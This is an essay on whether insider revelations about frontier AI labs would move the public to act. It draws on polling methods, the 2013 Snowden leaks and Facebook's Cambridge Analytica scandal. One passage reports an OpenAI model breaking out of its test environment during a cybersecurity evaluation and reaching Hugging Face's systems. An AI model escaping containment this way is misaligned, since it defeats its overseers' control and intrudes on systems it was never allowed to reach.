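# Would whistleblower revelations about frontier AI labs mobilize the public?

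## What counts as a revelation and how a public response is measured

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. Outsiders see little of what happens inside them, including safety test results, security lapses and arguments over whether a model is ready for release. Since 2024, some employees have gone public with what they knew or feared, and US lawmakers have proposed several bills to protect people who do so. Such revelations mobilize the public if they lead people to act to change what a company or government does. Whether they do is a separate question from whether the revelations are true or important.

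Supporters of the bills often assume that the public will react. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the leading federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, it would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. Twenty-two advocacy groups wrote in a letter supporting the bill that past disclosures "gave the public and policymakers the evidence needed to act," as quoted by Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argued more cautiously that transparency lets the public respond to malpractice, but that its effects are diffuse and hard to measure, and that it is often insufficient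 alone. Their argument leaves open how often the public responds when it has the chance.

### Disclosures, warnings and admissions

Journalists use the word "whistleblower" for people who do different things. A disclosure makes an organization's hidden information public without its consent, as when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave reporters documents on secret surveillance in 2013. An insider warning is a public statement by a current or former employee that the work is dangerous, and it need not contain any new fact. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued one in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The autumn 2026 statements by Anthropic and OpenAI staff, including Jacob Coxon's resignation, also count as warnings. Companies also make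 admissions themselves, as when OpenAI wrote in an April 2025 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI's admission is arguably more alarming than anything in the 2024 letter, and the company volunteered it, so the size of the danger alone probably doesn't explain which revelations people react to. A warning adds testimony that someone with inside access is worried enough to speak, sometimes despite serious personal consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. But readers can't check testimony the way they can check a leaked memo, and the signatories pointed out that AI companies had already acknowledged the risks they described. Warnings and disclosures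 also overlap. In the same letter, the signatories complained about broad confidentiality agreements, a claim about company conduct that is closer to a disclosure.

The distinction also limits how far research on corporate scandals applies. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) defines a scandal as a violation of a law or norm that is exposed and draws intense, disapproving media coverage. A warning about a future model may involve no violation. The 2024 signatories wrote that many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated." Findings about scandals should therefore apply better to a leak that exposes lying or lawbreaking than to a researcher's resignation letter.

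### The response ladder

Public responses range from reading a headline to organizing a protest. The response ladder orders them roughly by how demanding they are, and each rung requires a different kind of measurement.

| Rung | What changes | Suitable measures | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | People learn of the revelation | Survey questions on how closely people followed the news; search volume | Searches record curiosity, which may not be concern |
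| Opinion | Views of the company, the risk or regulation | The same poll question, repeated before and after | Changes in wording or sample can look like changes of mind |
| Private behavior | What people use, buy or share | Usage, sales and traffic data | The data do not record motives |
| Collective action | People press a company or government to change | Crowd counts, contacts with lawmakers, donations, votes | Numbers are small, and organizers may exaggerate them |

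The boundary between the upper two rungs is blurry, partly because a company's traffic data doesn't show why people cancel. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription out of unease has changed private behavior, but cancelling alongside thousands of others to force a change of policy is a boycott, which is collective action.

Far fewer people respond in demanding ways than in easy ones. Klandermans (2015) notes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6–7% of people said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past 12 months, 17–18% had boycotted a product, and 25–26% had signed a petition. Those figures cover every cause, so responses to one revelation about one industry would account for only a share of them. If 1% of American adults wrote to Congress about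 an AI lab, that would be more than two million people, but a normal national poll with a margin of error of three points could easily miss them.

Many sympathizers drop out before taking part in a protest. Klandermans argues that willing people rarely act until somebody finds them and asks them, usually through a union, a church, a party or friends. They also consider whether enough others will turn up to make the effort worthwhile, and a law that makes AI safer would also protect people who stayed home. Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, studied about 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate demonstration and found that personal networks and motivation each mattered at different stages of recruitment. An insider at an AI lab can give people a motive to act, but others have to do the organizing.

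### How measurements mislead

People overstate what they have done, and probably overstate what they will do even more, since they don't have to keep a promise to a pollster. The time frame of the question also matters. By 2008, 42% of French respondents said they had joined a lawful demonstration at some point in their lives, but we can infer very little from that about how many would march next month.

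The experiment by Culpepper and colleagues provides good evidence about opinion but much weaker evidence about action. In 2023 they surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 3,986 completed both rounds. In the second round, some participants were randomly assigned to read an article about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained private data on up to 87 million Facebook users, while others read a neutral article about a retailer. On a five-point scale, the scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. It also raised salience, meaning how important the issue was to people personally, by 0.44 points across the four countries. Stated willingness to protest, sign petitions, contact representatives or seek information rose overall, but the increases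 in France and the United Kingdom were too small to distinguish from chance.

That study measured people's intentions for the coming year and did not follow up on what they did. It also showed the article to everyone in the treatment group, whereas outside an experiment most people may never read past the headline, if they see it at all. The results are best read as an estimate of how a scandal affects people who take it in.

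A single poll taken after a leak can't measure a change in opinion. If 70% of people favor stricter AI rules the week after the leak, the same share may have favored them the week before. Comparing the result with an earlier poll doesn't help much if the wording was different.

The opposite mistake comes from a ceiling effect, the limit on how far concern can rise when most people are already concerned. If 80% of respondents already call themselves worried, a shocking disclosure can add at most 20 points, and the holdouts are presumably the hardest to persuade. A pollster who lumps "somewhat" and "very" worried together will also miss everyone who moves from one to the other. Culpepper and colleagues found a pattern that resembles a ceiling effect. The scandal article raised support for regulation by 0.125 points among people who were already angry at big technology firms, compared with 0.316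 among those who were not. The angry group may instead have learned less from the article because they already knew the Cambridge Analytica story, which was five years old by then. Either way, unchanged concern in a poll of already worried people is weak evidence that a revelation had no effect, so it makes sense to check salience and behavior too.

Other events also make it hard to measure the public response to a revelation. In July 2026, Congress and the press were focused on an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an insider had published a warning that week, a later rise in public concern could have come from the warning, the break-out, or both.

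### Interrupted time series

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by measuring the same thing many times. An interrupted time series compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a dated event. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls the method arguably the "next best" approach when random assignment is impossible, as it always is with a real leak.

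In an invented example, a monthly poll measures support for stricter government regulation of AI labs. Over six polls, support rises steadily from 50% to 55%. A disclosure then makes the news, and support is 61% in each of the next six polls. The average before the disclosure was 52.5%, so a simple comparison suggests a lasting gain of 8.5 points. But support was already rising by a point a month, so the analyst has to estimate where it would have gone without the disclosure.

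| Month | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual support (%) | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Support if the old trend had continued (%) | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Difference (points) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On this reading, the disclosure produced a jump of five points that had vanished by month 12. In the equation from the 2020 corrigendum by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, which fixed an error in their widely used tutorial, the model is

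Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here Y is support, T is the month, T₀ is the month the event takes effect (7 in the example), and X is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The baseline β₀ is 49, the trend before the event β₁ is +1 a month, the immediate jump β₂ is +5, and the change in trend β₃ is −1 a month.

Real polls are noisier than this, and six readings on each side would be a small sample. In the original tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), Lopez Bernal and colleagues also stress the need to state in advance what shape of effect to expect, a step that researchers often skip. Otherwise, an analyst can look at the data and pick whichever pattern seems most impressive. The method removes only change that was already under way, so if a second event happens in the same month as the disclosure, the jump will include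 the effects of both.

### Two routes to policy

Even a well-measured change in public opinion may have little connection to what governments do next. On the direct route, a revelation stirs the public, and public pressure then leads politicians to act. On the indirect route, politicians, regulators or a company's own staff act first, perhaps while most people are barely aware of the revelation.

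Journalism scholars have long doubted that exposés normally change policy by changing public opinion. In *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991), David Protess and colleagues examined six investigative reporting projects, using opinion surveys from before and after publication. According to Kramer's review, *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, they found no consistent relationship between shifts in opinion and changes in policy. Sometimes policy changed regardless of public opinion, and sometimes it stayed the same despite an outcry. In one case, the policy outcome came from reporters and officials working together during the investigation.

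Politicians have already acted quickly on AI without waiting for a popular campaign. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that by July 23, 2026, House members had responded to the OpenAI incident with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. No insider prompted that bill, but it shows how quickly the indirect route can work. The route can also take years. In October 2026, five years after Frances Haugen leaked internal Facebook documents, three members of Congress cited her when they introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office, shows that they timed the bill to a new film about Haugen. Because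 the bill protects reports to a regulator, it could work as intended even if the public never heard about a single case.

The routes can also combine. Culpepper and Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash*, which *Prospect* reviewed, that scandals turn vague public discontent into outrage. They write that scandals "open a window of opportunity for policy entrepreneurs", who can then pass laws that would normally stand no chance. Politicians may also act before the public is angry because they expect it to be. This makes it hard to tell how much the public contributed to a new law. A law passed after a leak is good evidence of mobilization only if something else, such as a surge in calls to lawmakers before they acted, connects the law to public pressure.

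### What older cases can tell us

AI labs have a short history of revelations, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) likewise draws on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to design an AI whistleblower program. Older cases can be studied through years of sales figures, polls and legislation. Whistleblowers in those cases also faced powerful companies, technical subject matter and a public occupied with other concerns, as AI insiders do.

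The comparison is weakest on harm. Tobacco companies hid evidence about a product that was already killing people, while many AI warnings concern systems that don't exist yet, and some labs publish alarming assessments of their own models. Bommasani and colleagues, who use tobacco and oil as case studies, say they are not suggesting that AI companies share those industries' motives or will follow the same path.

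Selection bias is another problem, and probably a more important one. People remember Snowden and Haugen because the press covered them heavily. Most leaks never become scandals, and nobody runs polls about them. Famous cases therefore likely overstate how strongly the public responds to an ordinary disclosure, from an AI lab or anywhere else.

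## The Snowden disclosures about US surveillance in 2013

Researchers measured the public's response to Edward Snowden's leak unusually closely. Reporters published the first stories on June 5 and 6, 2013. They revealed a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of who its customers called, who called them, when and for how long, but not what they said. They also revealed PRISM, a program that required large American internet companies to share data about foreigners and could incidentally pick up Americans' messages. Snowden named himself as the source on June 9. Over the following months, his documents exposed, among other things, taps on fiber-optic cables and efforts to break the security of mobile phones (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, 2015).

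### A slow turn in opinion

Most people heard the news, but only a minority followed it very closely. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reports a poll of 1,004 adults taken from June 6 to 9, while the story was breaking. In the poll, 27% said they were following the phone-records story very closely, and 35% said not at all closely. Respondents called the phone tracking acceptable by 56% to 41%, but the question mentioned court orders and the aim of investigating terrorism, which probably made the program sound better.

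A week later Pew Research Center asked, without mentioning court orders, whether people approved of the government collecting phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts." The question first appeared in *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013). Pew repeated it for *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) and *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014), so the answers form a short trend.

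| Poll dates | Approve (%) | Disapprove (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 12–16, 2013 | 48 | 47 |
| July 17–21, 2013 | 50 | 44 |
| January 15–19, 2014 | 40 | 53 |

Each poll surveyed about 1,500 people, so the small difference between the June and July results could be due to chance, but the ten-point fall by January is too large for that. Opinion hardly moved in the first six weeks, but it turned against the program over seven months of further stories.

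Pew hadn't asked this question before the leak, so the trend can't measure the effect of the first stories. But on a broader question Pew had asked in October 2010, 32% said they worried more that anti-terrorism policy went too far in restricting civil liberties than that it gave too little protection. In July 2013, 47% said so, outnumbering those with the opposite worry for the first time since Pew began asking in 2004. Other events between the two polls may have caused some of that 15-point rise. The largest shift, 35 points, was among Republican voters who agreed with the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to federal power. They had learned in May 2013 that the tax agency had singled out conservative groups for scrutiny.

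Opinion of Snowden himself changed less than opinion of the surveillance program, and most people wanted him prosecuted. In June 2013, 49% said the leak served the public interest and 44% said it harmed it, but 54% wanted the government to prosecute the leaker. By January 2014, approval of the program had dropped, but support for prosecution stood at 56%. Even among people who disapproved of the surveillance, 45% wanted him prosecuted. So the public could turn against the surveillance without liking the whistleblower. It may have helped that many people thought the leak served the public interest. In December 2010, only 29% had said that of WikiLeaks' publication of diplomatic cables.

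All of these figures depend on how pollsters described the surveillance. In its *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), Pew Research Center randomly assigned respondents to different descriptions. Some heard about phone numbers and dates, and others about recordings of calls or the text of emails. Only some descriptions mentioned court approval. Pew warned that such changes "can have a major effect on levels of public support."

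### Democrats and Republicans trade places

The government had faced a similar controversy under George W. Bush. In December 2005 reporters revealed that the NSA was listening to some international calls without court approval, and in May 2006 they revealed that phone companies were giving it customers' records. Pollsters asked about surveillance under both Bush and Obama, which allows a comparison of public opinion under a Republican and a Democratic president. Pew compared 2006 polls by ABC News and The Washington Post and by Gallup and USA Today with its own from June and July 2013.

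| Share agreeing (%) | Republicans, 2006 | Republicans, 2013 | Democrats, 2006 | Democrats, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's surveillance of calls is acceptable | 75 | 52 | 36 | 64 |
| I would feel my privacy was violated if the government had my data | 28 | 68 | 77 | 53 |
| News media should report secret anti-terrorism methods | 26 | 43 | 59 | 45 |

In 2006, the acceptability question concerned eavesdropping on suspects without court approval, while in 2013 it concerned tracking millions of people's calls with court approval. But a change of program or wording would ordinarily shift both parties' answers in the same direction, and they moved in opposite directions. The privacy question is more comparable because it concerned phone records in both years, though internet activity was added in 2013, and it showed an even larger reversal. Many people seem to have based their answers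 on which party held the White House.

A 40-point rise among Republicans and a 24-point fall among Democrats largely offset each other, so the national share who would feel violated rose only from 57% to 63%. Party loyalty seems to have weakened as the stories continued. Between June 2013 and January 2014, approval of the data collection fell from 58% to 46% among Democrats and from 45% to 37% among Republicans.

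President Obama won back little support when he announced reforms in a speech on January 17, 2014. The January poll was under way at the time, and approval was no different in the three nights of interviews after the speech than in the two nights before. Half of the respondents had heard nothing about his proposals.

### What people said they changed

When Shelton and colleagues surveyed 475 adults between November 2014 and January 2015, 87% had heard at least a little about the surveillance. Of those, 34% (30% of all adults) said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Most of the steps were small. Among people who knew of the programs, 17% had changed their privacy settings on social media, 15% used social media less often, 14% spoke in person more and 13% avoided certain words online.

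Few people took up stronger tools. For email encryption, 46% had neither adopted nor considered it, and another 31% didn't know about it. For Tor and similar software, which hides a user's identity online, the figures were 40% and 39%. In WFDD's *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*, survey co-author Mary Madden said that some people feared encryption would make them look suspicious, while others felt they lacked the expertise or the time. A sense of helplessness, or digital resignation, may also have contributed, as 91% of adults told Pew they had lost control over how companies used their data.

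Unlike opinions, these behaviors did not differ notably by party. They varied more with how much people had heard about the surveillance. Of those who had heard "a lot," 38% said they had substantially changed how they used email, search engines or another technology, compared with 25% of everyone who knew about it. Hearing more may have led people to change their behavior, or people who already cared about privacy may have followed the news more closely.

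The survey probably overstates the leak's effect. Respondents were recalling 18 months of their own behavior, after Pew had reminded them of government spying. A quarter of those aware of the programs said they were using more complex passwords, but a strong password gives little protection against an agency that gets data directly from companies. Hackers' large thefts of customer data were also in the news, and were a more natural reason to change passwords.

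### What people did online

Three studies used traffic data instead of relying on people's memories. They tested for a chilling effect, in which people avoid doing something legal because they think the government may be watching.

In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) used an interrupted time series analysis to study Wikipedia traffic. He took terrorism-related keywords from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and matched them to 48 English-language articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." He fitted separate trends to the articles' combined monthly views before and after June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014 that totaled 81 million views. In a separate survey, 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring. Their average rating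 was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which Penney considered noteworthy, though it is below the midpoint.

| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views, June 2013 | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | −995,085 (over 30%) | No significant change |
| The same, without "Hamas" | −693,617 (just under 25%) | From +41,421 a month to −26,092 |
| 30 that raised the most privacy concern | −225,867 (about 26%) | Rise turned into a fall |
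| Security agencies and related topics, after removing outliers | −90,921 (about 19%), not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | About −15% | No significant change |

Penney removed the "Hamas" article because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. It drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, against an average of about 72,000 outside the two war months. Removing it is defensible, but his evidence for a lasting decline depends on doing so, because the long-term trend doesn't change after the disclosures if the article is included.

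The effect also looks smaller when compared with changes in traffic to other articles. Traffic to all of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month, so Penney attributed only the remaining 10 percentage points or so to surveillance fears. Views of the security articles fell by 19%, close to the 26% drop for the most sensitive terrorism articles. When he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last, the gap widened, with drops of 7% for the security articles and 25% for the terrorism articles. That correction strengthens his case, but the estimated size of the chilling effect varies with the method.

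Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier studied Google searches with a similar before-and-after design. By Penney's account, they also used the Homeland Security keywords, asked independent raters which terms were sensitive, and used popular searches as a rough comparison group. They found about a 5% drop in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Their data came from Google Trends, which uses a sample and reports popularity on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than the number of searches. They also couldn't tell whether worried users had stopped looking or had moved to a search engine without ties to PRISM.

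In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and Tor use from May 2013 to January 2014. According to Penney's summary, privacy behavior changed immediately after the first stories, but the change "faded quickly." Preibusch acknowledged that relying on Bing might have biased his results by an amount he couldn't estimate.

All three studies found some immediate change, so they differ less than they first seem to. They also tracked different behavior. Anyone can easily skip an article about car bombs, and keep skipping it without thinking about the NSA again. Tor takes effort to install and slows browsing, so a burst of curiosity after a news story may not turn into a habit. Preibusch's data also ended seven months before Penney's, although a longer series is more likely to be affected by unrelated news.

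### The dispute over Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's result as evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest readership before May 2013, and only two in May. Total views excluding the "Hamas" article peaked in April. Salzberg argued that because Penney's model had a single break, fixed in June, it would produce an apparent June effect even if the decline had started earlier. He also objected that the comparison articles were poor controls because their readership hadn't followed a similar path before the leak.

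In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that plotting the articles separately made the pattern hard to see through the noise. Salzberg had highlighted the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which raised little privacy concern among the survey respondents. Readership of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose before June and fell afterward. To rebut the theory that readership peaked before June, Penney also compared models with breaks in March, April, May and June, leaving out one month of data at a time. Salzberg (2019) repeated his criticisms in *Second Salzberg Declaration*.

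Salzberg's count of peaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a noisy series can peak in any month with a big news story and average readership may still drop later. The timing of the April peak is a stronger objection. In that month two men bombed the Boston Marathon and a Texas fertilizer plant storing ammonium nitrate exploded, which would have sent readers to the articles that Penney considered most telling. As their interest faded, views would have fallen around June even without Snowden's disclosures. Penney replaced the April figure for ammonium nitrate with an average of the neighboring months and still found a decline, but that adjustment covers only one article.

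The shift to mobile phones makes both sides' evidence harder to interpret. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out that Penney's article data covered only desktop computers, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That could explain some of the long decline, though it should also have reduced views of the security articles, whose trend didn't change significantly. Salzberg showed that in many months after mid-2015, views of the terrorism articles were back at their earlier peak levels. But his later figures included mobile readers, so part of that recovery may come from counting more devices.

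A modest drop in the summer of 2013 is still plausible, because Google searches also fell. The evidence that it lasted for years is weak. The court eventually dismissed Wikimedia's suit on state-secrets grounds, according to Midpage's summary of *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*.

Even if Penney's highest estimate is right, people were trying to avoid surveillance, which put no pressure on the government to stop it. This counts as changed private behavior on the response ladder, but it is close to the opposite of mobilization.

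### From small protests to the USA Freedom Act

Americans protested in small numbers. On July 4, 2013, a new group called Restore the Fourth, named after the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, held rallies in dozens of cities. The larger ones drew hundreds of people. On October 26, the Stop Watching Us coalition marched in Washington. Its organizers estimated attendance at more than 2,000, which is fewer than one in 100,000 American adults, even though the coalition included both civil libertarians on the left and Tea Party supporters on the right. Easier actions attracted far more people. The coalition's petition gathered over half a million signatures, and organizers of an online day of action in February 2014 counted tens of thousands of calls to Congress.

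Congress began to act before the autumn protests. On July 24, 2013, seven weeks after the first story, the House narrowly rejected an amendment to cut back the phone program, 217 to 205. Pew's poll that week found approval of the surveillance six points ahead of disapproval, so lawmakers weren't responding to majority opposition. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican, had helped write the Patriot Act, the 2001 law on which the phone program rested. By then, The Guardian noted, he had become a leading critic of the NSA and was preparing a bill. That bill became the USA Freedom Act.

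Obama also appointed an outside review group, which the Benton Institute's *President Obama’s NSA copout* describes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal panel, recommended ending bulk collection of phone records. In his January 2014 speech, Obama proposed taking the records out of government hands. HuffPost's *Obama's NSA Speech Fails To Register With Americans, Poll Finds* called this his most significant proposal and expected it to struggle in Congress. A bill to make the change passed the House that May, but in November it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate.

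A deadline and a court ruling then helped the bill pass. The legal authority for the phone program was due to expire on June 1, 2015, so supporters of surveillance could no longer win by blocking change. On May 7, a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorized bulk collection. The House passed a revised version of the bill by 338 votes to 88 within a week, and Obama signed it on June 2. The law ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records, but PRISM continued largely as before. Phone companies now kept the phone records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request specific ones.

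The leak had made that court case possible. Earlier in 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out another challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had collected their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the phone-records case, was a Verizon customer, and Snowden's first published document showed that Verizon was handing over its customers' records to the NSA. An insider's warning that the NSA was going too far would not have given the lawyers comparable evidence, however many people had read it.

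PRISM had embarrassed technology companies in front of foreign customers, and in December 2013 eight of them, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, added to the pressure by jointly calling for limits on surveillance. Yahoo also began encrypting webmail connections by default in January 2014, and Apple strengthened the default encryption on iPhones that September. These changes gave more protection even to people who had never considered using an encryption tool.

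The reform therefore came mostly by the indirect route. Public disapproval in both parties still helped somewhat, by making it safer for Republicans and Democrats to vote together. But the votes, lawsuits, corporate lobbying and deadline did not depend on large crowds.

### Stronger feelings in Germany, weaker ones in Britain

Germans reacted much more strongly than Americans. A poll for the broadcaster ARD in November 2013, shortly after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, found that 60% considered Snowden a hero and only 35% still saw the United States as a trustworthy partner. Organizers of a Berlin march that September counted about 20,000 people, roughly ten times the turnout in Washington, though Germany has only a quarter of the US population. Yet two weeks after the march, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on digital privacy, won just 2.2% in the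 national election, barely more than in 2009. In Britain, whose intelligence agency featured heavily in the documents, only about a fifth of respondents told YouGov in October 2013 that the security services had too much power.

Public anger did not determine the content of the laws that followed. Britain's parliament passed an act in 2016 that put bulk surveillance on an explicit legal footing, roughly as one would expect from the polls. But Germany's parliament did much the same that year, expressly authorizing its foreign intelligence service to intercept foreigners' communications from German soil. Of the three countries, only the United States ended a major bulk program, though its protests were far smaller than Germany's.

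## Facebook's two leaks: Cambridge Analytica in 2018 and the Haugen documents in 2021

Facebook is a better test than the NSA's phone-records program of whether a disclosure changes what people use, because anyone could delete a Facebook account, while Americans couldn't opt out of the program. Insiders embarrassed the company in March 2018 and September 2021, and it had many of the same users both times. Until early 2024 it published how many people logged in each day, so we can compare what users told pollsters with what they did.

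### What Christopher Wylie disclosed

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan also obtained information on tens of millions of people who had not taken the quiz. He broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, which wanted to infer people's personalities and aim political advertising at them. The firm later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

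The Guardian had published much of this in December 2015, when Cambridge Analytica was working for another Republican candidate, Ted Cruz, but the story drew little attention. Facebook told Kogan and the firm to delete the data but didn't notify the people whose data they had taken. Then Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who had helped set up the data collection, took documents to The New York Times and Britain's Observer. Their stories in March 2018 put the number of affected users at 50 million, which Facebook later raised to as many as 87 million. Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg stayed silent for five days, according to PR News' *Just 41% of Americans Trust Facebook to Obey Laws* (2018).

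The 2015 article had little effect, so the basic facts were evidently not enough to cause a scandal. By 2018 Trump had won the presidency, and a named insider, Wylie, was describing the scheme on camera. Either change could explain why people now paid attention, so it's hard to say how much Wylie contributed.

### Trust in Facebook before and after

The most dramatic poll result came from the Ponemon Institute, an American privacy research group. In the week after Wylie's revelations, only 27% of respondents agreed that "Facebook is committed to protecting the privacy of my personal information," down from 79% in 2017. Business Insider's *Trust in Facebook has spectacularly nosedived after its enormous data breach* (2018) gives the sample as 3,000 people. Fox News reported that the figure began to recover after two weeks, but it fell again after Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April.

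The 52-point drop probably overstates how much people turned against the company. Ponemon asked about the exact promise that the news had just discredited, and someone could stop believing that promise but still enjoy using Facebook. Other measures moved far less. Gallup (2018) found that 43% of users were very concerned about invasion of privacy on the site in April 2018, up from 30% in 2011, and some of that increase may have come before the scandal.

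Morning Consult, a polling company, tracked opinion of Facebook through both leaks. Piacenza (2021), in *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America*, reports that 18% of American adults had an unfavorable view of Facebook before March 2018. The share then rose steadily to 35% in October 2021. That is a substantial decline in reputation, but it happened over three and a half years that included several other scandals.

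Americans also trusted Facebook less than its rivals, which suggests that they were reacting to Facebook itself and not only to technology companies in general. A Reuters/Ipsos poll on March 21–23, 2018 found that 41% of Americans trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws. More people trusted Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Yahoo, according to The Star's *Americans less likely to trust Facebook than rivals on personal data* (2018). In a Harris Poll that Fortune (2018) covered in November, 22% trusted Facebook with their personal information, compared with 39% to 49% for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple. By then hackers had also stolen contact details from up to 30 million Facebook users, so Cambridge Analytica can't account for all of the gap.

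### Breaks, deleted apps and daily users

The hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread within days of the stories. Brian Acton, who had co-founded WhatsApp and sold it to Facebook, told his Twitter followers it was time to delete Facebook. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) reports that many adult users surveyed from May 29 to June 11 said they had pulled back from Facebook in the previous 12 months.

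| Action in the past year | Share of Facebook users (%) |
|---|---|
| Adjusted privacy settings | 54 |
| Took a break of several weeks or more | 42 |
| Deleted the app from their phone | 26 |
| At least one of these | 74 |

These figures can't measure the effect of the scandal. More than nine of the 12 months they cover came before it, and Pew had no comparable figure for an earlier year. Engadget (2018) pointed out that nobody could tell whether such rates were normal. People who deleted the app could also keep their accounts and log in through a browser.

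Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to have taken a break or deleted the app, even though the scandal involved Trump's campaign and some conservatives were accusing Facebook of suppressing their views. Age mattered much more. Among users aged 18 to 29, 44% had deleted the app, compared with 12% of those 65 and older. Young people may have cared more about privacy, or they may have had more alternatives. The users most clearly reacting to privacy concerns were the 9% who had downloaded the data Facebook held on them, which the company had made easier after the scandal. Of these users, 47% had deleted the app.

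Little of this led people to leave Facebook, according to the company's own counts of average daily users, in millions.

| Quarter | US and Canada | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 184 | 277 |
| January–March 2018 | 185 | 282 |
| April–June 2018 | 185 | 279 |
| July–September 2018 | 185 (old method: 186) | 278 (old method: 284) |
| October–December 2018 | 186 | 282 |

Investors were watching for a #DeleteFacebook effect, according to The Drum's *Facebook reels from slowest-ever growth as privacy woes gnaw at long-term profits* (2018). They found none in North America, where the number of daily users stayed flat. Facebook lost three million daily users in Europe in the second quarter, its first quarterly decline there since at least 2009 (MM+M, 2018).

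But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also took effect that quarter, in May 2018, and Facebook had to show European users screens that explained its data practices and asked for their consent. The EU had adopted the regulation two years before Wylie went public, so it wasn't a response to the leak. On Facebook's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2018 Results Follow-Up Q&A call* (2019), finance chief Dave Wehner told analysts that without GDPR, the number of European users would have grown in both the second and third quarters. He had an obvious interest in blaming a regulation, but the North American figures support him, since the scandal centered on an American election and Americans didn't have to go through the GDPR process.

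The apparent further loss in the third quarter came from a change in counting. Facebook had been mistakenly counting some signals as user activity, and it stopped doing so that quarter without revising earlier figures. Its slides for the first-quarter 2019 results also give the third-quarter numbers under the old method (Facebook, 2019). By that count, Europe had already recovered to 284 million users, more than before the dip.

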